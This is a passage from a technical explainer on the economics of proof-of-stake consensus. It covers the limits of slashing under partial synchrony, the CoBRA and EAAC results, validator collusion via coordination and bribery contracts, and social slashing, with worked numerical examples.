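2. X is dead, and Y and Z are honest. Y leaves in the same way.
3. X and Z are honest, Y cheats, and the network delays every message between X and Z. Y acts towards X as in the first case and towards Z as in the second.

In the third case, X and Z build conflicting ledgers, and Y spends the same coins on both. Y also asks to withdraw its deposits on both ledgers and receives them 21 days later. When the network recovers, X and Z can prove that all three members of Y double-signed, but there are no deposits left to confiscate.

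To keep Y's deposits, X would have needed a rule that blocks withdrawals while Z is silent. If Z has crashed, that rule would trap honest validators' deposits for as long as Z stays down. A longer withdrawal delay would not help either, because under partial synchrony the network can stay slow for longer than any fixed delay.

This argument comes from *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024). In its proof, the partition has to last for the withdrawal delay plus three times the ledger's confirmation time. With a withdrawal delay of 21 days and a confirmation time of one minute, that is 21 days and three minutes.

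A protocol is "expensive to attack in the absence of collapse" (EAAC) if a fork is costly only for the validators who cheated. Assuming that the price of the coin does not change, honest validators must always be able to recover what they invested, and after any fork the cheating validators must end up with less than they invested.

Under partial synchrony, no protocol can both meet this standard and keep running with a share ρ of the stake in Byzantine hands if the adversary may control a share of 1 − 2ρ (Theorem 4.2). In the usual case, where ρ is just under a third, this limit is just over a third. The proof is stronger than the theorem requires, because the cheaters have sold their coins before anyone notices the fork and so escape even a collapse in the coin's price.

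The limit on coalition size is the same as the one found by counting votes. In a group of 101, pRFT's quorum stops any coalition smaller than 51 from forking the ledger, even without a penalty. A coalition of 51 can fork the ledger and, if the partition lasts long enough, withdraw its deposits before the penalty applies. Under partial synchrony, deposits therefore guarantee nothing beyond what the quorum already guarantees.

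In CoBRA, Avarikioti and colleagues extend the proof to rational validators and show that no quorum works under partial synchrony if there are at least half as many Byzantine validators as honest ones (Theorem 3.1).

For example, 100 validators may include 20 Byzantine, 40 rational and 40 honest ones. The quorum can be at most 80, because the Byzantine validators may stay silent. The coalition of 60 Byzantine and rational validators votes on both sides, and each side has 20 honest validators, so both sides reach 80. The rational validators gain from this even if they make only one coin each, since they get their deposits back before the two sides compare records. In Theorem 3.3, where cheating validators do lose their deposits, the proof needs double payments of unlimited size.

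The clients cannot protect themselves by waiting. If a client waits a month for news of a rival block and the partition lasts two months, the news will not arrive in time.

### A second, longer limit on delay

The solution is to assume a limit on delay, but this limit can differ from the one that sets the ledger's speed. Budish and colleagues use two. Δ is the usual delay, perhaps a second, and the ledger's speed depends on it. Δ* is the worst delay, perhaps a day or a week, including the time validators would need to reach each other by other means if the network failed. The withdrawal delay has to grow with Δ*, which Budish and colleagues see as the reason Ethereum's is so long.

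Their Theorem 5.1 gives a protocol that works normally under partial synchrony when less than a third of the stake is Byzantine. If no message takes longer than Δ*, the protocol also meets the EAAC standard against any adversary with less than two-thirds of the stake.

The protocol is a version of Tendermint with a third stage of voting. Two stages would allow a hidden fork. Suppose three of the seven firms cheat and block X gets five first-stage votes. Only A and B cast second-stage votes for X, while the cheats hold back theirs. In the next round, the cheats, C and D finalise a conflicting block Y, so X appears abandoned. Months later, after withdrawing their deposits, the cheats publish their three second-stage votes for X, which makes X final too.

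With a third stage, the cheats cannot finalise X without a third-stage vote from an honest validator, which casts that vote only after seeing the complete second-stage certificate. It passes that certificate on, and together with the first-stage certificate for Y this proves the fraud. All honest validators then have the proof within 2Δ* of the first one moving on to the next epoch, a period with a fixed set of validators. Each epoch lasts longer than 2Δ*, and a validator that leaves must wait one more epoch for its deposit, so the proof arrives before the cheats can withdraw. The method fails if the cheats hold two-thirds of the stake, because they could form every certificate themselves and keep them secret.

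Honest validators must also agree on a ledger in which the cheats identified by the proof have lost their deposits. Suppose the total stake is 900 coins and the cheats hold 500. If the proof identifies cheats holding 300 of those coins, the other cheats still hold 200 of the remaining 600. That third is enough to stall an ordinary vote, so the validators use the Dolev–Strong protocol for this decision, with a delay of Δ* between its rounds.

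If the adversary holds a share s of the stake, it keeps at most (s − 1/3)/s of its coins, or nothing if s is a third or less. With 450 of the 900 coins, it loses 300 and keeps a third of its stake. With 540, it keeps 44%. No protocol can guarantee a larger loss, because the adversary needs to double-sign with only a third of the total stake and can follow the protocol with the rest of its coins.

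The two-thirds limit can rise if the ledger tolerates fewer failures. A protocol that only has to keep running while less than a fifth of the stake is Byzantine can punish adversaries that hold up to four-fifths of it.

### Validators that may be offline

The positive result also assumes that every honest validator with stake is online. Neu and colleagues proved that a ledger that keeps running however many participants leave cannot be accountable, even if every message arrives on time. Budish and colleagues extend this result from identifying cheaters to punishing them. Their Theorem 4.1 states that a protocol that keeps running in this way cannot meet the EAAC standard if the adversary may control half of the resources.

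The reason is the same one that prevents accountability. A newcomer who sees a complete ledger from each half of the group cannot tell which half was hiding, so any rule that confiscates the guilty half's deposits would confiscate the honest half's if the roles were reversed.

This gives the results for a ledger that has to tolerate the classical share of Byzantine stake:

| Message delays | Honest validators | Adversary's share of stake | Can the ledger always punish the cheats alone? |
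|---|---|---|---|
| Known limit | Some may be offline | 1/2 or more | No |
| No known limit | All online | 1/3 or more | No |
| Known limit | All online | From 1/3 to just under 2/3 | Yes |
| Known limit | All online | 2/3 or more | No |

Suitable protocols do not fork at shares below those in the first two rows. Budish and colleagues regard Ethereum's inactivity leak as a way to enforce the assumption that validators are online, because it penalizes them for being offline.

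Neu and colleagues tested their compromise, a fast ledger with an accountable one behind it, on 4,100 nodes worldwide. The fast ledger confirmed blocks after about 72 seconds on average, and the accountable one caught up at intervals of at least five minutes. Both kept growing when a quarter of the nodes were adversarial. A café may accept a payment once it is on the fast ledger, but somebody selling a car should wait until it reaches the accountable one.

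### Capping what a fork can earn

EAAC requires only that cheating validators lose something, but deterring a rational validator requires a loss at least as large as its gain. CoBRA's remaining two impossibility theorems describe the obstacles to imposing such a loss when messages arrive within a known time Δ*.

Theorem 3.5 states that quorum protocols fail even then if there are at least as many Byzantine validators as honest ones. With 33 Byzantine, 34 rational and 33 honest validators, the quorum can be at most 67, which the Byzantine and rational validators can reach together. They can sign a separate block for every client without showing any of these blocks to an honest validator. A validator that spends the same coin at 34 shops gains 33 coins, more than a deposit of 32. Even if each shop waited for Δ*, it would hear of no conflict, because no honest validator knows of one.

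Theorem 3.7 concerns smaller coalitions that still need some honest votes to fork the ledger. During one delay period, the network can keep two groups of honest validators apart. The coalition loses its deposits afterwards, but the fork is still profitable if the coalition can double-spend without limit. No protocol can therefore both withstand such coalitions and finalise every transaction less than Δ* later than the original protocol would. A designer has to delay payments or limit how much can go through at once.

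CoBRA combines a waiting period with a limit on value. Each validator records, by its own clock, when it received the certificate for a block. If Δ* passes without a conflicting block, the validator finalises the block, whatever its value. It finalises newer blocks only while their combined value stays within one validator's deposit. If it sees a conflict, it stops finalising all blocks.

Validators record these decisions as signed finality votes in later blocks, and a client accepts a payment once the ledger contains finality votes from 2f + 1 of the 3f + 1 validators. At most 2f validators are Byzantine or rational, so at least one honest validator has applied the cap to each payment that a client accepts.

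Deposits stay locked for more than 2Δ*, twice the period that the cap covers. Suppose Δ* is one day, and the coalition finalises block X with A's help at noon on Monday. A's message may not reach B until noon on Tuesday, so at 11:59 that morning B may still help to finalise a conflicting block Y. B's message about Y can take until Wednesday to reach A. If a cheating participant asked for its deposit on Monday, the deposit must still be locked then. By the same reasoning, a withdrawal period of 21 days, as on the Cosmos Hub, is long enough if no message takes more than about ten days.

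### An attack that exactly breaks even

For example, in a group of seven firms with a quorum of five, two firms are Byzantine, P and Q are rational, and A, B and C are honest. Each firm has a deposit of 2 coins, so the cap limits each honest firm to finalising at most 2 coins' worth of recent payments.

The four cheats propose three conflicting blocks, one each for A, B and C, and sign all of them. Each block has five votes, four from the cheats and one from an honest firm. In each block the cheats pay the same 2 coins to a different shop. They receive goods worth 6 coins for 2, a gain of 4. If the Byzantine firms leave the whole gain to P and Q, each gets 2 coins and loses a 2-coin deposit.

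If f Byzantine and f rational validators collude, they can create f + 1 conflicting blocks and gain coins worth f deposits, so each rational validator gains an amount equal to its deposit. A smaller coalition gains much less per rational member. With 100 validators and deposits of 32 coins, 33 Byzantine and 17 rational validators can create only two branches. They gain 32 coins, or about 1.9 per rational validator, and each rational validator loses its deposit.

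Side payments do not make this profitable. If all 33 rational validators join and create two branches, 32 of them can sign one block each, and only one has to sign both. The gain is 32 coins, exactly enough to compensate that validator for its deposit.

However, a small bribe can break an exact tie. CoBRA calculates the payoff for joining a fork as the double-spent coins minus the lost deposit. This leaves out bribes, although Byzantine validators can save their participation rewards and use them to pay a rational validator to join. Setting the cap below the deposit would leave a margin, but the margin would have to exceed what the Byzantine validators can save.

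### Faster payments when participation is high

A low cap would be a nuisance on a busy ledger, so CoBRA raises it when many validators have signed recent blocks. Each additional signature means that more honest validators are on the same branch, which leaves fewer for the coalition to deceive. With 100 validators and deposits of 32 coins, the limits are:

| Different signers during the last Δ* | Value that can become final without waiting |
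|---|---|
| 67 to 75 | 32 coins |
| 76 | 44 coins |
| 80 | 52.8 coins |
| 84 | 66 coins |
| 85 or more | No limit |

Any 85 signers include at least 19 of the 34 honest validators, which is more than half. No rival branch can also have 85 signers, so only one branch can be free of the cap. The coalition may still deceive up to 15 other honest validators, but they see low participation and apply the cap.

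Avarikioti and colleagues examined a million consecutive Cosmos blocks and found that participation exceeded this threshold, roughly five-sixths, in more than 99% of them. The longest run below it was 147 blocks, or about 15 minutes. On a median day, about $180,000 changes hands in that time, less than the smallest deposit of any active validator (about $470,000), so even then the cap would not have delayed an average flow of payments. For Ethereum, they cite average daily participation above 99%, which is encouraging but does not show how many blocks exceeded the threshold.

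The comparison with deposits depends on the penalty, and CoBRA assumes that a validator that cheats loses its whole stake. If the $470,000 is a validator's whole stake, the Cosmos Hub's usual penalty of 5% would support a cap of only $23,500. The measurements were also taken on ledgers that nobody was attacking. In a group of 100, 16 silent validators can bring the cap back, although the only effect is to delay large payments.

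### Recovering from a fork

If more than f validators are Byzantine, they can fork the ledger, and the cost won't deter them. CoBRA then aims to repay the victims. It can do so if fewer than five-ninths of the validators are Byzantine, and Byzantine and rational validators together make up less than two-thirds. In a group of 100, that allows 55 Byzantine and 11 rational validators.

When honest validators discover a fork, they stop finalising blocks, exchange all their certificates and wait for 2Δ*. They return to the last block that cannot have a rival and execute all the conflicting branches one after another in a fixed order. If coins have been spent twice, they pay the recipient out of the cheating validators' deposits. The cap ensures that there is enough money, because at most 33 × 32 = 1,056 coins can have been double-spent and the proof of fraud lets the validators confiscate at least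 34 × 32 = 1,088. They burn the rest and sign a new starting state, all within 4Δ*.

The limit of five-ninths arises for the same reason as in the example with 900 coins. After the fork, 34 of the 55 Byzantine validators are gone, and the other 21 make up just under a third of the 66 remaining validators.

Avarikioti and colleagues assume that rational validators stay out of such forks because forking isn't profitable. But the bound of one deposit per rational validator relies on at most f validators being Byzantine. With 55 Byzantine and 11 rational validators, the coalition can create 34 branches, and the 11 can share 1,056 coins, or 96 each, against a deposit of 32. The recovery still works, since the confiscated deposits cover the losses and all 66 coalition members are expelled, but honest play is no longer the best choice for a rational validator in this range.

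### Clients that wait

Theorem 3.5 rules out larger coalitions only for clients that accept a block without asking anyone else. *Playing the SMR Game with Existential Honesty* (Avarikioti et al.) removes that condition. Its clients share certificates with full nodes, at least one of which is an honest record-keeper, and wait for two delay periods.

A client waits twice the limit on delay before accepting a block, so that the block's certificate has time to reach the honest record-keeper and then every other client. Suppose the limit is ten seconds and a shop receives a certificate for block X at noon. A copy reaches the honest record-keeper by 12:00:10 and every other client by 12:00:20. The customer's friend receives a certificate for the conflicting block Y at 12:00:05 and plans to accept Y at 12:00:25, but refuses because X has arrived by then. The shop accepts X at 12:00:20 unless it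 has heard of Y by that time, in which case both refuse.

Since two honest clients never accept conflicting blocks, validators can't profit from double payments by forking, and the ledger needs no cap. But any client that sees the conflict before accepting either block freezes permanently. Deposits now protect the ledger from such freezes. To cause one, the Byzantine validators need at least one rational validator to double-sign, and they must pay it more than its deposit minus its share of one block's fees. An adversary with savings of about one deposit can therefore cause a freeze if it is willing to lose its own validators' deposits.

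Every payment has to wait, so if the limit on network delay has to cover a week of disruption, even buying a coffee takes two weeks.

Withdrawals create a further problem for clients that go offline. Once the members of an old committee have their deposits back, they can sell their signatures on a rival version of history for any positive amount. A client that was offline during this period sees two validly signed versions and cannot tell which record-keeper is honest. Avarikioti and colleagues prove that a client keeps the usual guarantees if it is offline no longer than deposits stay locked. If committees can choose their successors, no safe protocol that keeps running for clients that are always online can guarantee progress to a client that is offline longer. Such a client is never deceived, but it may never be able to accept a payment again.

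### When the assumed limit turns out to be wrong

If a partition lasts longer than Δ*, CoBRA's cap no longer applies, because validators on each side see no conflict for a day and finalise everything. Only the underlying protocol's guarantee remains, which holds if at most f validators deviate for any reason. The protocol of Budish and colleagues likewise falls back on the classical one-third bound. Its limit on delay has to hold only for a period around the attack, so a long outage without cheating does no harm. Which weaker guarantee would survive for clients that wait is an open question.

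Protection that comes from a larger quorum, as in pRFT, is unaffected. But pRFT's deposit no longer deters double-signing if its owner can withdraw it before being punished. A failed attempt to double-sign then lowers the player's payoff only if it spoils the round. Otherwise, honest play gives the same payoff.

The deposit may still deter a rational validator that cannot predict the network. If it believes a partition has a 2% chance of outlasting the withdrawal delay, its expected loss from forking with a deposit of 32 coins is 31.36 coins, so a cap of 31 coins would make forking unprofitable on average. CoBRA leaves such probabilistic networks to future work and assumes that one adversary controls both the cheating validators and the delays. The 2% estimate does not apply to a coalition that can cause a partition, or that waits until one has begun and has reason to think it will last.

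## Coordinated attacks that escape the penalty

A cheating participant can keep its deposit even when every message arrives on time. Chung and Liu-Zhang (September 2026) argue that a penalty must be included in a finalised block to take effect, so cheats who control which blocks become final can decide whether they are punished.

Suppose five of the seven firms double-sign. The other two soon have the proof and submit it, but a block needs five votes, and the five cheating firms vote only for blocks that leave the proof out. They ask for their deposits back, wait 21 days and collect the money. The penalty fails because it can't be imposed without votes from the firms it would punish.

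### Looking for accomplices

The usual argument for slashing is that it makes coalitions harder to form. A validator that wants to fork the ledger needs accomplices. Without deposits, it can look for them at no cost by signing two conflicting blocks and waiting to see whether enough others do the same. With slashing, it loses its deposit for signing both blocks, so it must sacrifice its own money to learn whether anyone else is willing.

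This argument fails if validators can discover each other's willingness another way. Chung and Liu-Zhang model an attack with two stages. In the first, validators use a smart contract (a program that the ledger runs) to declare that they would take part. A declaration is not a vote for any block, so it does not break the standard rule against double-signing. After a deadline, the contract adds up the voting weight of the validators who enrolled. If the total is large enough, they fork the ledger and keep all penalties out of it until they have withdrawn their deposits. Otherwise, everyone keeps following the protocol.

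A coalition is "large enough" if it reaches the monopoly threshold, the smallest voting weight with which any coalition can finalise two conflicting blocks and also control which transactions enter later blocks. A coalition as large as the quorum can do both without other votes, so five of the seven firms are enough, as are 68 members of a group of 101 with a quorum of 68. A smaller coalition may succeed if it can divide the honest validators, so the exact threshold depends on the protocol and the network.

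### The payoff and the equilibrium

Validator i's payoff is

uᵢ = ε × Aᵢ − sᵢ × Bᵢ.

ε is i's gain from a successful fork and sᵢ is its stake. Aᵢ is 1 if i has enrolled and the fork succeeds, and 0 otherwise. Bᵢ is 1 if any finalised branch of the ledger confiscates i's stake, or if the fork succeeds and i fails to withdraw its stake on both branches in time.

In Theorem 3.3, every rational validator enrols and carries out the plan. Each gets ε if the rational validators together reach the monopoly threshold, and 0 otherwise. Even if a rational validator knew which validators were rational and which were honest, it could not do better by changing only its own strategy, so Chung and Liu-Zhang call this an ex post Nash equilibrium.

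The proof has two cases. If the rational validators fall below the threshold, none of them can trigger the attack alone, so none can get more than 0. If they reach it, each gets ε, the maximum payoff.

By Corollary 3.5, honest play cannot be a dominant strategy if the rational validators reach the threshold. When the others carry out the plan, a rational validator gets ε by joining and 0 by staying honest, so honest play is not a best reply.

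No validator loses its deposit when the plan works, so any gain ε > 0 is enough, whether a validator has staked 32 coins or 3,200. The usual deterrence condition multiplies the stake by the chance of punishment, which is zero here.

It has to be almost exactly zero, however. If the plan fails with probability η and a failure costs the stake, joining is better than honest play only if

ε > (ε + s) × η.

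With a stake of 32 coins, the gain must exceed about 0.03 coins at a failure rate of 0.1% and about 1.7 coins at a failure rate of 5%.

### What could go wrong for the coalition

Chung and Liu-Zhang describe their construction as idealised. In Assumption 3.2, they assume that every step of the plan reaches the ledger on time, on every branch. They consider this assumption mild because a coalition above the threshold controls the blocks. But the coalition also has to keep both branches running until its last member has withdrawn.

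The larger gap is that their model contains only rational validators and honest ones, who never enrol. It has no Byzantine validators or validators who enrol to sabotage the attack. Enrolment is not binding, so more validators may enrol than will go through with the attack.

To see how much this matters, take a group of 101 with a quorum of 68, stakes of 32 coins and a gain of 0.5 coins, and suppose that a fork by fewer than 68 members fails. These are the payoffs of a validator P:

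| What the other 100 do | P stays out | P enrols and double-signs | P enrols but does not double-sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 enrol | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 67 enrol and double-sign | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 80 enrol and double-sign | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 80 enrol, 30 double-sign | 0 | −32 | 0 |

In the last row, only 31 validators double-sign, including P. The other 70 are enough for a quorum, so they can record the penalty. Carrying out the plan is therefore not a dominant strategy either. Corollary 3.5 requires only one situation where honest play is inferior, such as the second row. Predicting that validators will actually attack requires much more, because each of them would have to trust at least 67 others to go through with it.

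The third row follows Chung and Liu-Zhang's assumption that every enrolled member receives the gain, including those who do not help. Because a deviator keeps its share, the equilibrium is harder to achieve, but the theorem still holds. With 81 members and the slightest risk of punishment, however, each member does better by letting the others double-sign. If 14 members do this, only 67 are left and the attack fails. A coalition could avoid the problem by paying only those who take part, but then someone has to check who did and divide the money.

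The gain also has to come from a victim, such as a shop that hands over goods for a payment that one branch omits. Because the contract is public, shops and exchanges can see that 68 validators have enrolled, and they can stop accepting payments before the fork begins. The model excludes this response by fixing ε in advance.

### Why the result does not contradict pRFT's bound

Once the gap in pRFT's view change is repaired, a fork requires 51 of 101 participants, one more than Srivastava and Gujar's limits allow. The monopoly threshold is therefore between 51 and 76, the quorum size. If only 50 validators are willing to attack, the contract never reaches the threshold, everyone follows the protocol, and Corollary 3.5 does not apply.

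CoBRA has a similar margin, since its limit of 66 Byzantine and rational validators out of 100 is one below the quorum. But Avarikioti and colleagues also assume that rational validators ignore promises that the ledger does not guarantee. A contract on the ledger can make some of these promises credible by holding money and releasing it only under set conditions.

A larger quorum raises the number of accomplices that an attack needs, but no protocol can limit how many validators are willing to join. pRFT's bound in effect assumes that at least 51 of the 101 validators would turn down a profit even if it carried no risk. A coordination contract only reveals how many validators were already willing, so it does not have to persuade or pay anyone. If 76 were willing, the group was outside pRFT's limits before the contract existed.

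There is little evidence on how many validators would refuse. *STAKESURE* notes that most Ethereum validators run MEV-Boost, an add-on that earns them extra income from an auction over transaction ordering. This shows that most validators are willing to change their software for money, although running MEV-Boost is not an attack and breaks no slashing rule.

Even within pRFT's limits, a coalition may be able to keep its deposits. If pRFT burns a deposit through a transaction in a later block, 26 members can censor that transaction by turns, just as they could a customer's payment. A deposit stays locked until the group has produced a set number of blocks. If that number is 1,000, the coalition needs about 39 full rotations of the leadership. The 75 rounds with honest leaders fail in each rotation, or about 2,900 rounds in all. A type-1 participant that loses 1 coin per failed round would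 rather give up a deposit of 2 coins, but a participant that doesn't mind stalls could wait for the deposit to unlock.

### Payments from outside

In Chung and Liu-Zhang's game, nobody pays the validators to attack. *Breaking Blockchain Rationality with Out-of-Band Collusion* (Zhang, Bastankhah and colleagues, 2023) adds a briber who places money in a contract on a second blockchain. Validators who join the contract lock up a deposit there. Members must follow the honest protocol until they hold enough voting power for the attack, and then carry out a double payment. Any member that disobeys loses its deposit.

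Suppose a validator earns 10 coins when the ledger runs normally, and a member of the attacking coalition earns 12 when the attack succeeds. If too few validators join, everyone earns 10. If enough join, members earn 12 and outsiders earn less. Joining is never worse than honest play and sometimes better, so honest play is weakly dominated. Everyone joining is also a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that any validator that left alone would earn less.

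This claim is stronger than Corollary 3.5 because of the members' deposits, which make it unprofitable to join and then back out. A rational member therefore need not worry about the last row of the table. A Byzantine member willing to lose its deposit could still back out.

The result requires strong assumptions: all validators are rational, the second blockchain is secure for reasons other than its validators' self-interest, and a perfectly reliable feed tells the contract what is happening on the attacked ledger. The attack must also leave each member of the coalition better off than honest play would, even though members double-sign. Zhang and colleagues justify this for Ethereum as Chung and Liu-Zhang do, by assuming that the coalition keeps proofs of the double-signing out of the ledger. They knew of no such attack on a major cryptocurrency, and suggest that coordination may be too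 difficult, that validators may fear a fall in the coin's price, and that some may refuse on principle.

A briber can also pay validators to do something the protocol allows. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) presents three bribery contracts for Ethereum and reports that the attacks are surprisingly cheap. One contract, PayToExit, pays validators to leave, which raises the briber's share of the remaining stake. For example, a briber with 250 of 900 staked coins has less than a third. If the owners of 150 other coins leave, the briber has a third of the remaining 750. No stake is slashed because nobody has double-signed.

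### When slashing helps against bribes

Whether a deposit deters bribery depends on what the briber pays for. *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of bribe on a synchronous network. In guided bribing, the briber pays a validator for double-signing, whether or not the ledger forks. In effective bribing, the briber pays only if the attack succeeds.

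Without deposits, honest play by everyone is no longer an equilibrium under guided bribing, because a validator who double-signs alone does no damage and still collects the bribe. Under effective bribing, honest play remains an equilibrium, because one validator alone cannot earn the bribe.

Slashing can make honest play an equilibrium under guided bribing. Karakostas and colleagues prove in Theorem 8 that, if no validator can carry out the attack alone, this happens exactly when no bribe exceeds the value of the recipient's deposit. But they show in Theorem 9 that everyone taking the bribe can also be an equilibrium, if each bribe is worth at least as much as the recipient's deposit will be worth after the attack lowers the coin's price.

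Suppose a validator has deposited 32 coins worth $2,000 each, or $64,000 in total, and an attack would cut the price to $500. If everyone else is honest, the validator would lose the $64,000 deposit by accepting a $20,000 bribe, so it refuses. If everyone else has taken the bribe, the price will fall whatever the validator does, and refusing saves a deposit worth only $16,000, so it accepts. Both outcomes are equilibria. The further the attack lowers the price, the smaller the bribe needed to sustain the dishonest equilibrium, and if the coin becomes worthless, any bribe is enough.

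Karakostas and colleagues also estimate that slashing can withstand a bribery budget of up to a third of all deposits, since a fork exposes at least that share to slashing. At prices of 26 January 2024, this bound was $21.5 billion for Ethereum, $793 million for Cosmos and $30 million for Polkadot. Below the bound, there is an equilibrium in which too few validators accept bribes for the attack to succeed, though the dishonest equilibrium may also exist. The figures assume that a validator that cheats loses its whole deposit. With the Cosmos Hub's usual penalty of 5%, the figure for Cosmos would be about $40 million.

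Their model assumes that the ledger carries out the penalty whenever there is proof. Chung and Liu-Zhang reject this assumption for coalitions above the monopoly threshold. If such a coalition can block the penalty, refusing the bribe in the example no longer saves even $16,000, and the dishonest equilibrium needs only a token payment.

### A fall in the coin's price

Validators hold the coin they would be attacking, so a successful fork may cost them far more than they gain. Chung and Liu-Zhang leave this loss out of the payoff function. Suppose the fork would bring each member $1,000 and lower the coin's price by 10%, which costs the owner of 32 coins $6,400. If exactly 68 validators are rational, each can prevent the attack by not enrolling and so avoid a net loss of $5,400. If 69 are rational, none can prevent it alone. Each then loses $5,400 by joining and $6,400 by staying out, so joining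 is still the better reply.

Theorem 3.3 therefore fails as stated, because the plan is not an equilibrium for every set of rational validators. It is an equilibrium only when the attack has more members than it needs, and then all of them would be better off if nobody attacked. Srivastava and Gujar reason that players tend towards the more profitable equilibrium, so the rational validators should stay honest here.

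*STAKESURE* argues that a fall in the coin's price gives almost no protection against bribery. Consider a validator with 32 coins at stake that earns 1 coin for honest work. A briber offers it 1.1 coins if the attack fails and 0.1 coins if it succeeds, in money that keeps its value. If the attack fails, the validator ends up with 33.1 coins by accepting and 33 by refusing. If the attack succeeds and makes the coin worthless, the validator gets 0.1 by accepting and nothing by refusing. *STAKESURE* concludes that accepting is the dominant strategy and that the attack costs the briber almost nothing.

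This overlooks the case where the attack needs exactly one more member. A validator in that position ends up with 33 coins by refusing and 0.1 by accepting. Accepting is therefore not dominant, but it still has the higher expected payoff if the validator thinks the chance of being decisive is below about 0.3%. That may be realistic in a large group with many willing members, but validators in a small group have more reason to refuse.

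A fall in the coin's price is even less of a deterrent to a validator that has bet against it. Yeo and Zhang (2025), in *Rational Censorship Attack*, cite earlier work on short selling, in which someone sells borrowed coins and buys them back after the price has fallen. Their own paper studies an attack meant to leave the price unchanged. A coalition ignores the messages of the remaining validators and takes their share of the rewards. If 90 of 100 equal validators do this, each member's share rises from 1% to 1.11%. Yeo and Zhang assume that the price holds as long as the number of excluded validators stays below a threshold that everyone knows. Under these assumptions, one public message can start the attack without a bribe, and joining it is an equilibrium. In practice, the excluded validators would notice that their income had stopped and could say so.

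### Rewards for reporting

A designer could try to break up the coalition by paying members to report each other. Chung and Liu-Zhang answer with a counter-deposit. Every member locks up extra money, separate from its stake, and forfeits it if the ledger slashes any member. If a member can earn at most bⱼ by reporting validator j, its counter-deposit must satisfy

Dᵢ ≥ the sum of bⱼ over all other validators j.

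A traitor then forfeits at least as much as it could earn in rewards. According to Theorem 4.1, the attack remains an equilibrium if the ledger does not fork when enrolment closes.

The counter-deposits may be very large. In a group of 101 with a reward of 1 coin for each reported validator, every member must lock up 100 coins on top of its stake of 32. If reporters receive the whole confiscated stake, the counter-deposit rises to 3,200 coins. Chung and Liu-Zhang assume that locking up money costs nothing. If the money could earn 4% a year elsewhere, locking up 3,200 coins for 21 days would cost about 7.4 coins, and the attack would have to bring each member more than that. Large rewards for reporting therefore do not rule out the equilibrium, but they set a minimum gain below which the attack is not worthwhile.

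Another defence is to punish the declaration itself. Chung and Liu-Zhang reply with a version in which members enrol through accounts that nobody can link to a validator, so any rule that punished a validator for enrolling would risk punishing an honest one. The contract cannot link accounts to validators either, so it requires a deposit of at least 2ε per account and returns only one deposit to each validator that double-signs. A validator that opens two accounts gains 2ε and loses at least 2ε, so it does better with one.

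This deters anyone seeking to profit from extra accounts, but not someone who opposes the attack. Suppose that 30 of 101 validators want to attack and the contract waits for 68 accounts. An outsider can open the missing 38 and trigger the plan. The 30 then double-sign, and the other 71 validators are enough to record the penalty. With a gain of 0.5 coins and deposits of 1 coin, the outsider loses 38 coins and the attackers lose 960. Chung and Liu-Zhang's theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that honest validators never enrol and that everyone else seeks profit.

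### Compensation and enforcement from outside

Instead of destroying confiscated stake, *STAKESURE* uses it to compensate the victims of a fork. A fork does not harm everybody. If a trade takes place entirely on the ledger, both halves of it disappear from one branch together, so neither side loses. The victims are those who have handed over something the ledger cannot return, such as an exchange that has paid out dollars for coins. They can protect themselves by waiting until it is clear which branch users will accept, or by buying insurance.

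Time is divided into periods long enough for users to settle on a branch, and buyers must insure two periods ahead so that a fork cannot cancel their insurance. A fork exposes at least a third of the stake, which limits the total cover. With 900 staked coins, 300 are available, and the mechanism might reserve 240 for insurance and burn the other 60. The burn is needed because a cheat might buy all the insurance and collect its own fine, but it would still lose the 60 burnt coins. The amount burnt should also exceed what cheats could take from small uninsured traders.

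The compensation comes from the same deposits that a coalition above the monopoly threshold would withdraw. *STAKESURE* avoids this problem by assuming that users and node operators agree outside the protocol on which branch is real, and that the attackers' stake can still be confiscated. If the attackers hold a quorum on that branch too, users would have to remove them manually, for instance by adopting software that starts a new ledger without them.

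Researchers call this social slashing. It can be a vote among users, a recovery fork or a court case. Chung and Liu-Zhang restrict their result to penalties the protocol carries out automatically, and accept that social slashing may be the only effective remedy after an attack of this kind. Zhang and colleagues likewise list legal prosecution as one possible foundation for a secure blockchain.

The attack makes such enforcement easier because everyone can check the list of culprits and the coalition has to keep penalties out of the ledger for the whole withdrawal period. Users have that long to organise, which might be 21 days. Chung and Liu-Zhang's game ends at a fixed time and does not count anything that happens afterwards, including these responses.

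Social slashing has its own drawbacks. People may disagree about which branch to keep, especially if both appeared at about the same time. Anyone who had already bought coins from the cheating validators would lose them in a recovery fork. Users could also agree to remove validators who have done nothing wrong, and they would have to act without proof against a coalition that only censors.

Even an uncertain threat can deter an attack. A validator that has 32 coins at stake and would gain 0.5 coins by attacking should stay honest if it thinks there is more than a 1.6% chance that someone outside the protocol will take its stake.
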